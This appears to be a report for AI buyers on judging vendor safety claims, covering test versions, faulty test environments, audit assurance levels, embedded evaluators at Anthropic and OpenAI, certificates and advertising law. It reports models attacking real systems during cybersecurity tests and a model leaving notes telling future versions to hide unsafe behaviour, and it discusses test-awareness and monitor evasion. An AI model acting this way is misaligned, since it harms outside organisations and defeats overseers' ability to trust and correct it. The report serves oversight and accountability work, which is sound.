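A good test result may also come from a different version of the model, or from the same version with different settings or safeguards. The external testing of Mythos 5.2 is an example. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, that estimate concerned a different internal model. METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, and that version "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the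 released model".

In this case, the mismatch probably makes the estimate of Mythos 5.2's research ability too high, which errs on the side of caution. A buyer can't count on the error being in that direction, because the training between an early version and the final one may make the model refuse more requests or fewer. A vendor that relies on tests of an early version should repeat at least some of them on the final one and report the difference.

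A vendor can also change a product without changing its name. UK AISI recommends testing again after major updates and new features. Smaller changes may matter too. Williams and colleagues found that rates of bad behaviour often varied more during the life of one ChatGPT model than between that model and the next. Changes in what users asked for and updates to the system prompt may each explain part of the variation. Whatever the cause, a rate that OpenAI measured in the week of release could be wrong a month later.

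A buyer can check for unannounced updates by sending the same prompts at regular intervals, but small changes are hard to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting that a failure rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, the buyer would need to run about 2,300 independent prompts before the change and another 2,300 after it. A set of 50 prompts would reveal only a drastic change.

### Faulty test environments

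A test can also go wrong because of the environment it runs in. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three cases where its models had reached real organisations' systems. According to a commentary in SC Media, two of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed. In one case, a model tried to solve a practice challenge by publishing a malicious software package on a public website, and computers outside the test downloaded and ran it.

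OpenAI disclosed a similar case in a test by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for several AI developers. OpenAI's model was told it had no internet access, but it did. Its fictional target happened to share a name with a real website, and the model broke into that site, treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular later said that its customers' disclosures all stemmed from the same fault in one test scenario. It fixed the fault and notified those affected.

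Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, but this isn't the chance that a model will attack a real system. Most of the runs may have had no internet access, and those runs can't show what a model would do with it. To estimate that chance, Anthropic would have to count only the runs in which the model could have reached the internet.

The fault also makes the test results harder to interpret. If a model solves a challenge by using the internet, the result doesn't show that it could do so offline. If a model attacks a real website after mistaking it for a fictional one, the result doesn't show that it would attack a company it had identified as real, though the damage is the same.

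Because Irregular's customers used the same faulty scenario, their results weren't independent. A buyer who saw two developers report similar results might take the second as confirmation of the first, even though both could reflect one mistake by their shared evaluator.

The SC Media commentary recommends that evaluators keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the test environment, the network access the model actually had, and the settings of the model and its safeguards. With these records, an evaluator could quickly tell each customer whether a newly discovered fault had affected its tests. Without them, the evaluator might have to work out the answer months later, when the logs no longer exist. A vendor's statement that the environment was isolated isn't a substitute, since OpenAI's model had also been told that its environment was isolated.

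## Outside evaluators, audits and certificates

Most buyers can't inspect a vendor's training records or test unreleased versions of its models. An outside evaluator sometimes can, and may publish its conclusions. Their value to buyers depends on what the evaluator saw, what it had to accept without checking, and how much control the vendor had over the report.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary customers have. The few with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence when these evaluators tested, what they covered and what they published. The paper also reports that developers often updated a system after an assessment without letting the evaluators look at it again.

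### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. A high level does not mean the company is safe, because an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
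| AAL-1 (limited) | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a little internal information, usually for a few weeks | Most of what the company says | In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Part of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training data and logs, incident records, and staff in several departments, for months | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | We repeated the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
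| AAL-3 (high) | Every model in full, the training data, internal messages about safety, and any decision or process, for years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | We can see all major training runs, and the computing records show no large hidden ones |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Everything at AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody has a method of evasion unknown to the experts who designed the checks | The company kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

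Suppose a company says that a safety committee approves every release. An AAL-1 auditor can check that the written policy exists and interview a few key people. An AAL-2 auditor reads the committee's records and asks staff in different departments what happened. This auditor might discover that the committee met after the release, or that the company published only its best test results. The auditor also checks that the model being examined is the one customers are using. But a company could probably still hide a whole training run from an AAL-2 auditor.

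AAL-3 is meant to catch most concealment. The auditor would need cryptographic records of how the company used its computing power, such as the proofs of training that researchers are still developing. AAL-4 draws on the verification of arms control treaties, where each side assumes that the other will cheat if it can.

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples. They recommend AAL-1 for all developers of leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The top two levels aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and higher levels cost several million dollars a year.

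Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce co-wrote the paper. All three organizations assess AI developers, so these co-authors have an interest in more auditing. But the audit exercise by Marks and colleagues supports the basic idea that auditors find more with deeper access. Only the team without access to the weights and training data missed the hidden goal.

Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an audit can also mislead even when its findings are accurate. The auditor may examine a company's safest product while a riskier one is in use elsewhere. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may complete the same task as an agent, in small, innocent-looking steps. Or the company may protect its public product well but store the model's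 weights carelessly, so anyone who steals them can run the model without the safeguards.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR staff employee-like access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six of them have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models.

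Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can make METR remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the redaction covers.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator in it.

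The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, which is in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If SecureBio publishes a favourable review, readers won't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one. Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, but evaluators in its first tier lack the freedom to publish. The company says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review. A buyer who hears that outside experts reviewed Anthropic's work should ask which tier they were in.

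### How redaction worked in practice

METR had already spent much of the autumn inside Anthropic on a separate study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR concluded that the models' abilities on well-specified tasks were probably improving about twice as fast as before October 2025.

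METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. So readers know roughly where the gaps are, but they can't check the reasoning. This is a serious limitation because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

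In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. That concern is reasonable, but he also acknowledged that the information is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore had both a safety reason and a financial reason to redact it, and an outsider can't tell which mattered more.

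The project also showed what a buyer can gain from an evaluator who reads private documents. In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found a figure above two plausible. The public statement may have been true, but it sounded more certain than the company was.

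METR read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed low catastrophic risks, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On November 16 the company named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They have different jobs:

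- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It also intends to test how well OpenAI's monitors catch such behaviour.
- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
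- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing.

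*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms. The pilot lasts six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce's staff will see the unedited reasoning of a handful of models, selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier runs and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. They can ask for more, and will report publicly what they asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

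| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models and training checkpoints, with relevant code, data and records | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information it considers infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property | Anything beyond the agreed access, if it refuses a request |
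| Control over publication | No veto, but redactions in predefined categories | Redactions of confidential information, and limits on using what employees say | Redactions of non-public information, and no published results on internal-only models |

The rule on internal-only models could hide some of the most important findings from the public. As the Hugging Face attack showed, a model can do harm before customers use it. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its users, it can tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the full report, but it can't tell the public.

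If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from the logs. This protects OpenAI from an employee's mistaken remarks, but it also lets the company keep accurate ones out of the report if Apollo can't verify them. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

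Both Apollo and Transluce can also tell readers how redactions affected their findings. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it was unfavourable. These terms improve on those for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, where the companies under review approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

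METR's work at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI come closest to AAL-2 in length and access. To reach that level fully, the evaluators would also have to repeat some of the companies' own tests and confirm that the models they examined are the ones customers use. Transluce's pilot is nearer to AAL-1, though its access to unedited reasoning and old transcripts is valuable.

OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. A company that wants to know whether a chatbot gives its customers bad medical advice will learn little from them, even if the assessors do their work well.

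### Apollo's case for examining the training run

Apollo Research argues that third parties should assess training runs because testing only the final model comes too late. Developers use models internally before releasing them, and a finished model may behave well because it recognises a test. Records of its training may show how it behaved earlier. According to UA.News, OpenAI has reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A tester who saw only the final model might have missed this.

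A serious fault is also much cheaper to fix if the developer learns of it early. An evaluator who finds one the week before a release is asking the developer to delay the product and perhaps repeat months of expensive training.

Apollo plans to assess four claims about OpenAI's models. The first is that training didn't reward subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions. To check this, Apollo needs to see what the model did in training and which behaviour earned rewards. The second is that strong tests don't bring out subversion, and checking it is closer to ordinary red-teaming. The third is that the models haven't attempted subversion during internal use, and the fourth is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends on the fourth, because finding no attempts is weak evidence if OpenAI couldn't have detected them.

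An assessment of training can't replace tests of the finished product, because the developer may train the model further and customers will use it with different tools and instructions. Assessing training also requires access to some of a developer's most valuable secrets, which helps explain why developers and evaluators argue so much about redaction.

### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

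Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Each Transluce employee who takes part also needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to vet people before showing them its secrets, but one that can reject anyone could use that power to keep out its most troublesome critics.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on so much of what the assessors examine, or let it set different terms for each assessor. It also notes that an OpenAI footnote describes METR's assessment as less expansive than the one METR had proposed. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism.

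Limits on conversations with employees may do as much harm as limits on documents. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and she complained that none of OpenAI's assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which may deter employees from reporting something embarrassing.

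Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired, had been its technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said that OpenAI was quietly backing away from an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes credible assessors and useful investigations but insists that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He seems to be right, since Transluce says the same about its own access.

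Payment creates another conflict of interest, because auditors know that a company is unlikely to keep hiring one that embarrasses it. Transluce and its staff are therefore taking no money from OpenAI, which will provide only computing, equipment and temporary workspace. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

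Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent, because the company still controls access. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a broader assessment, but OpenAI could decline to invite it back. Someone else also has to pay the evaluator's staff, and $1 million for an AAL-2 audit is a lot of money for a non-profit.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. A separate body would accredit the auditors and check their work.

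Even an independent evaluator can have too little time to do the job. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a leading AI developer, because they would have to read a large volume of internal reports while designing their own tests, and would inevitably miss things. He notes that large banks, which Anthropic used as a comparison, get whole teams of resident examiners who draw on decades of established practice. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic, calling the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

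The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports Krell's point. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

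Apollo will have six people for four months, which is at most two person-years of work. That could be enough to test four specific claims about selected models, but not to show that OpenAI as a whole is safe. A short, honest list of what the evaluators didn't examine would help buyers avoid mistaking a test of those claims for evidence that the whole company is safe.

### What certificates cover

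Buyers are much more likely to receive a certificate than a report by an embedded evaluator. The usual certificates mainly cover how a company manages risk and protects data, and provide very little information about how its model behaves.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, published in December 2023, for managing AI within an organisation. To get a certificate, a company shows an outside certification firm that it has assigned responsibility for AI risks, assesses those risks, keeps records and corrects problems it finds. The auditor doesn't try to jailbreak the model. Suppose a company's procedure requires a red-team test before each release. The company may have followed that procedure perfectly even if the testers break the model within an hour and the managers record the result, accept the risk and release the model anyway.

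The certificate can therefore support a process claim, such as "we assess the risks of each model before release". It gives the buyer some reason to think that test records exist and that someone is responsible for them, but the buyer still has to ask for the results.

SOC 2 is a report by an accounting firm on a service company's controls. It always covers security and can also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and the reliability of the company's data processing. A Type 1 report assesses whether the company had suitable controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report is better evidence because the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year.

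A hospital that plans to send patient records to a hosted model has good reason to ask for a SOC 2 report, because a careless vendor could leak those records. But the auditor might confirm that only authorised staff can read the hospital's conversations and still not check whether the model gives dangerous advice. A good report also can't rule out a backdoor in the model or harmful documents in its training data.

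The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, launched STAR for AI in October 2025. This scheme deals more directly with the model, because its controls include the security of models and their training data. At the first level, a vendor answers a questionnaire about its own controls, so the buyer mostly relies on the vendor's word. The second level also requires an outside certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. Even then, the scheme mainly shows that the vendor has controls, not how often an adaptive attacker gets past them.

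All three can help rule vendors out. A company that can't say who is responsible for AI risk probably hasn't tested its model carefully either. But two vendors with the same certificates could have very different attack success rates.

Buyers should also check a certificate's scope and date. It may cover only one product or department, and the vendor may have earned it before releasing the model now on sale. If a reseller presents a certificate, the buyer should check whether it covers the reseller, the developer or the cloud company that runs the computers.

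### Audit laws and the White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

OpenAI presents its November programme partly as a way of keeping this promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that it agreed under the Accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the Accord but falls short of what Altman had pledged. If he is right on both points, a company can comply with the Accord without giving any evaluator the same access as an employee. A buyer who hears that a vendor complies with the White House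 Accord can therefore conclude only that some outside assessment is taking place.

State legislators have also taken up audits, in Illinois's SB 315 and two California bills from 2025. In its original form, California's SB 813 would have let the state attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Developers could have used a certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would have given them a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, so the bill's value would have depended heavily on how strictly the state supervised the certifiers.

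The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would require auditors, starting in January 2027, to enrol with a state agency before carrying out AI audits required by state law. It would also give people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. Enrolment would make auditors easier to identify and hold responsible, but it wouldn't prove that they were competent.

How useful an audit law is to a buyer depends on what it requires the auditor to check. If the auditor must check only whether a developer followed its own safety framework, the audit can support only claims about the developer's process. To support a claim about the model's behaviour, the auditor would have to test the model, or at least repeat some of the developer's tests, and publish how often the model failed.

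## When the law requires proof of a safety claim

A vendor in the United States can break the law by advertising a safety claim it can't support, even if no audit law applies to the vendor. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces this rule under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The rule long predates today's AI models and applies to them as it does to any other product.

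### The substantiation rule

An objective claim is one that can be true or false, such as "this filter blocks 95% of attacks". According to the FTC's policy statement (1984), anyone who advertises such a claim implies that they have good grounds for it, so they need a "reasonable basis" before publishing it. The same applies to claims that an advertisement only implies, as long as the FTC's reading of the advertisement is reasonable.

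A vendor can break the rule even if its claim turns out to be true. If it advertises the 95% figure in March without having tested the filter, a June test showing 96% doesn't excuse the advertisement. However, the FTC may consider later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case, and says that suing over a claim that has proved true is often inappropriate.

The amount of proof required depends on the type of claim, the product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of gathering evidence and what experts consider reasonable. A vendor would presumably need more evidence to call a model safe for medical advice than for film recommendations. If the advertisement mentions a level of proof, the vendor needs at least that much, so a vendor that writes "tests prove our model resists jailbreaks" must have those tests.

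Claims about safety face a stricter standard. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* lists practices that the agency has already found illegal. One is making claims about a product's "safety features" without scientific evidence that qualified people gathered objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. This standard is hard to apply to AI because the profession has few settled methods. A vendor that tested a safeguard only against fixed attacks could say that many developers do the same, while the FTC's expert could cite the studies in which adaptive attackers defeated such safeguards. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), vendors will probably need to show how they trained and tested the model, but the standards are still developing.

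### When "safe" needs proof

Advertisers don't need evidence for puffery, the legal term for obvious exaggeration and praise that nobody can measure. "Our engineers are passionate about safety" is probably puffery. "Safe for children to use alone" is an objective claim, because a tester can check how the model responds to a child.

The word "safe" can be puffery in one context and an objective claim in another, a distinction ANA (2024) draws for statements generally in its legal guide for advertisers. A court might treat "safe" as puffery if a vendor prints it under its logo. But if the word appears above a table of test results in a brochure for hospitals, readers will take it as a summary of the results, and the vendor should have evidence for that meaning. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Advertising and Marketing Standards* advises that companies must be able to support every objective claim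 a reasonable consumer might take from an advertisement.

### Workado's 98% accuracy

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The company advertised 98.3% accuracy and said the tool had been trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries.

According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had neither trained nor tested the model behind the tool. Students in Norway had built it for an undergraduate thesis and trained it only on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its 98.3% figure from the students' published test result for academic text. On other kinds of writing, the best accuracy the students measured was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-generated text.

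When the FTC announced the settlement, it compared two different measures. The advertised 98% was accuracy, the share of all texts that the tool classifies correctly, while the 53% was the share of AI-generated texts that it catches. The fair comparison is between accuracy figures of 98.3% and 74.5%. If the 74.5% and the 53.2% came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the tool recognised about 96% of the human ones and so did better than chance, although an official said it "did no better than a coin toss". Workado's claim was still unsupported, because its customers mostly submitted marketing text and it had no test showing 98% accuracy on such text.

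Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's final order of August 2025 bars it from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The company must keep its test data, its reasons for thinking the data suits the product's expected uses, and any evidence that contradicts its claims. The order requires no payment, but each later violation could cost up to $53,088.

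Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing as well. The FTC declined, saying that the order already offered consumers substantial protection. Customers might not see the company's own evidence either. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) said the company would have to post a description of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order doesn't include this requirement, although its definitions still refer to one.

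### IntelliVision's "zero bias"

IntelliVision sold facial recognition software to manufacturers and other businesses, which built it into products such as home security systems. The company advertised that the software had "zero gender or racial bias" and had been trained on millions of faces. It also told business customers that the software's accuracy was among the highest on the market.

The FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* relied partly on public tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory to which IntelliVision had submitted its software. The software's error rates differed by sex and region of birth, and it wasn't among the 100 best performers at matching two images of the same person. The company had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, then used technology to create variants of those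 images.

The FTC charged the claim about millions of faces as a false statement in its own right. A vendor can therefore face a charge for misdescribing its training data even if nobody shows that the model works badly as a result. The Workado complaint also described a false claim about training data, but its only charge concerned accuracy.

IntelliVision agreed in its settlement with the FTC not to make claims about accuracy or lack of bias without competent and reliable testing, according to the FTC's announcement of the final order.

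In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) argued that equal error rates are only one possible definition of "bias". IntelliVision hadn't said which definition it meant, so he thought it had to support its claim under every reasonable one, including equal error rates. By the same reasoning, a vendor that calls a model "safe" without explaining the word might need evidence both that the model resists jailbreaks and that it doesn't leak customers' data.

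Ferguson was speaking only for himself, but he based his argument on the FTC's existing policies and has since become its chairman. A vendor could also reply that "zero bias" is an absolute promise, while everyone knows that "safe" products sometimes cause harm. The vendor can avoid this dispute by defining "safe".

### Pieces Technologies' error rate

Pieces Technologies sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records for hospital staff. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used its products. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model presents as fact. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit.

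According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton called the stated rate "likely inaccurate" and alleged that Pieces might have violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures, Healthcare Dive reported.

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contain a severe error, a company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million, which was enough to sample from, but someone would need to compare each sampled summary with the patient's record. A hospital would also need to know what counts as "severe" and whether the rate is per summary or per statement. If each summary contains 20 statements, a rate of 1 in 100,000 statements means a severe error in about 1 in 5,000 summaries.

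Under the 2024 settlement, Pieces must either explain what its metrics mean and how it calculates them, or have an outside auditor substantiate them. An explanation would help hospitals understand the rate but wouldn't show that it is accurate. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that Pieces paid no civil penalty, although the law allows up to $10,000 per violation. The agreement lasts five years, but Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that the attorney general could end it after one year. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the rate was accurate or how much evidence would have been enough.

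### The FTC's position in late 2026

The FTC has become more cautious about some AI cases. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the agency to review orders and investigations that might unduly burden innovation. The FTC later cancelled an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. But Anthony DiResta, a consumer protection lawyer, points out that the agency still pursues companies for false claims about their AI products. For example, its case against Air AI and related companies over promises about earnings, refunds and performance led to an $18 million judgment.

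On July 1, 2026, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI systems. The FTC argues that customers expect these systems to aim for accurate answers, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers the answers towards another goal. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the theory covers "ideological or other objectives" and a company can reduce its risk by disclosing such goals prominently. For example, a vendor might have to tell customers that its model deliberately gives weaker answers about biology, even if the purpose is safety.

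Honest technical errors generally don't raise the same concern, and PYMNTS objects that the FTC has no test for telling them apart from deliberate steering. If a customer asks a model the same question 100 times and gets a slanted answer 30 times, the slant could come from the training data or from an instruction by the developer, and the customer can't tell which from the answers alone. This is a serious obstacle for outsiders but a smaller one for the FTC, which can demand the developer's staff messages and its instructions to the model.

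Critics also dispute the theory itself. The law firm ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the FTC's premise that reducing bias makes a system less accurate, and urges the agency to abandon the proposal.

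For safety claims, the most useful part of the proposal may be DiResta's narrower point that a company can deceive customers by misrepresenting how likely its model is to give wrong answers. The FTC wouldn't need to prove secret steering in such a case, because it could compare the advertised error rate with the company's evidence. It did something close to this with Workado. Comments on the proposal closed on July 31, and PYMNTS reports that the FTC hasn't said when it might adopt a final version. Even if adopted, a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can issue, according to the law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026).

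On September 30, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. Keith (2026) reported the next day, in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations. The investigation may not concern advertising, since the FTC can also act against unfair practices. If it does concern advertising, the public may hear little for a while, because the FTC's 1984 policy keeps most investigations of advertising evidence private until they end.

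### False statements about catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. These larger developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

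This ban demands less of the vendor than the FTC's rule. The FTC can win by showing that an advertiser lacked evidence, whereas California has to show that the statement was false or misleading. The law also exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption would probably protect an honest mistake, such as the one in Anthropic's June summary, which gave the alignment risk as "low" instead of "very low".

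New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, contains a similar ban, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, through certain routes such as help with making a weapon. Most buyers worry about more ordinary harms. A false claim about how often a chatbot gives patients the wrong dose would fall outside the law's ban on false claims, even if the errors harmed hundreds of people one at a time.

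### What EU law gives businesses that build on a model

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to supply documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help them meet their own legal duties. The documentation requirement follows the same timetable as the requirement to publish a summary of training content.

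Annex XII of the Act requires the provider to describe, at a minimum, the tasks it intends the model to perform, its acceptable-use policy, the model's design and size, and the technical requirements for connecting the model to other software. The provider must also describe the type and origin of the training data and how it selected and prepared that data. It gives this information directly to the customer, separately from the public summary.

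The list doesn't include the results of safety tests. Providers must record those results in separate documentation that regulators can request. A travel company that builds a booking agent could argue that it can't have a "good understanding" of a model's limitations without knowing how often prompt injections succeed. The provider could reply that a general description is enough, and the Act lets it protect trade secrets. A company that only uses a finished chatbot has no right to the listed information. Businesses that build on open-source models often don't either, because the Act exempts many of these models unless they pose systemic risk.

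### Claims that escape

A vendor can avoid most of these rules by being vague. A regulator can disprove almost nothing in "We take a responsible approach to safety," but a vendor that claims "our model refuses 98% of harmful requests" risks an investigation if its tests were poor. The law gives cautious vendors a reason to publish less, unless their customers insist on figures.

A precise claim may also escape enforcement if nobody examines it. The FTC could quote published test results against both Workado and IntelliVision, but it would have had none for a claim about an unreleased model or the recall of a private data filter. The FTC can demand the vendor's evidence without running its own test, but it first has to suspect a problem, and it can't investigate every system card.

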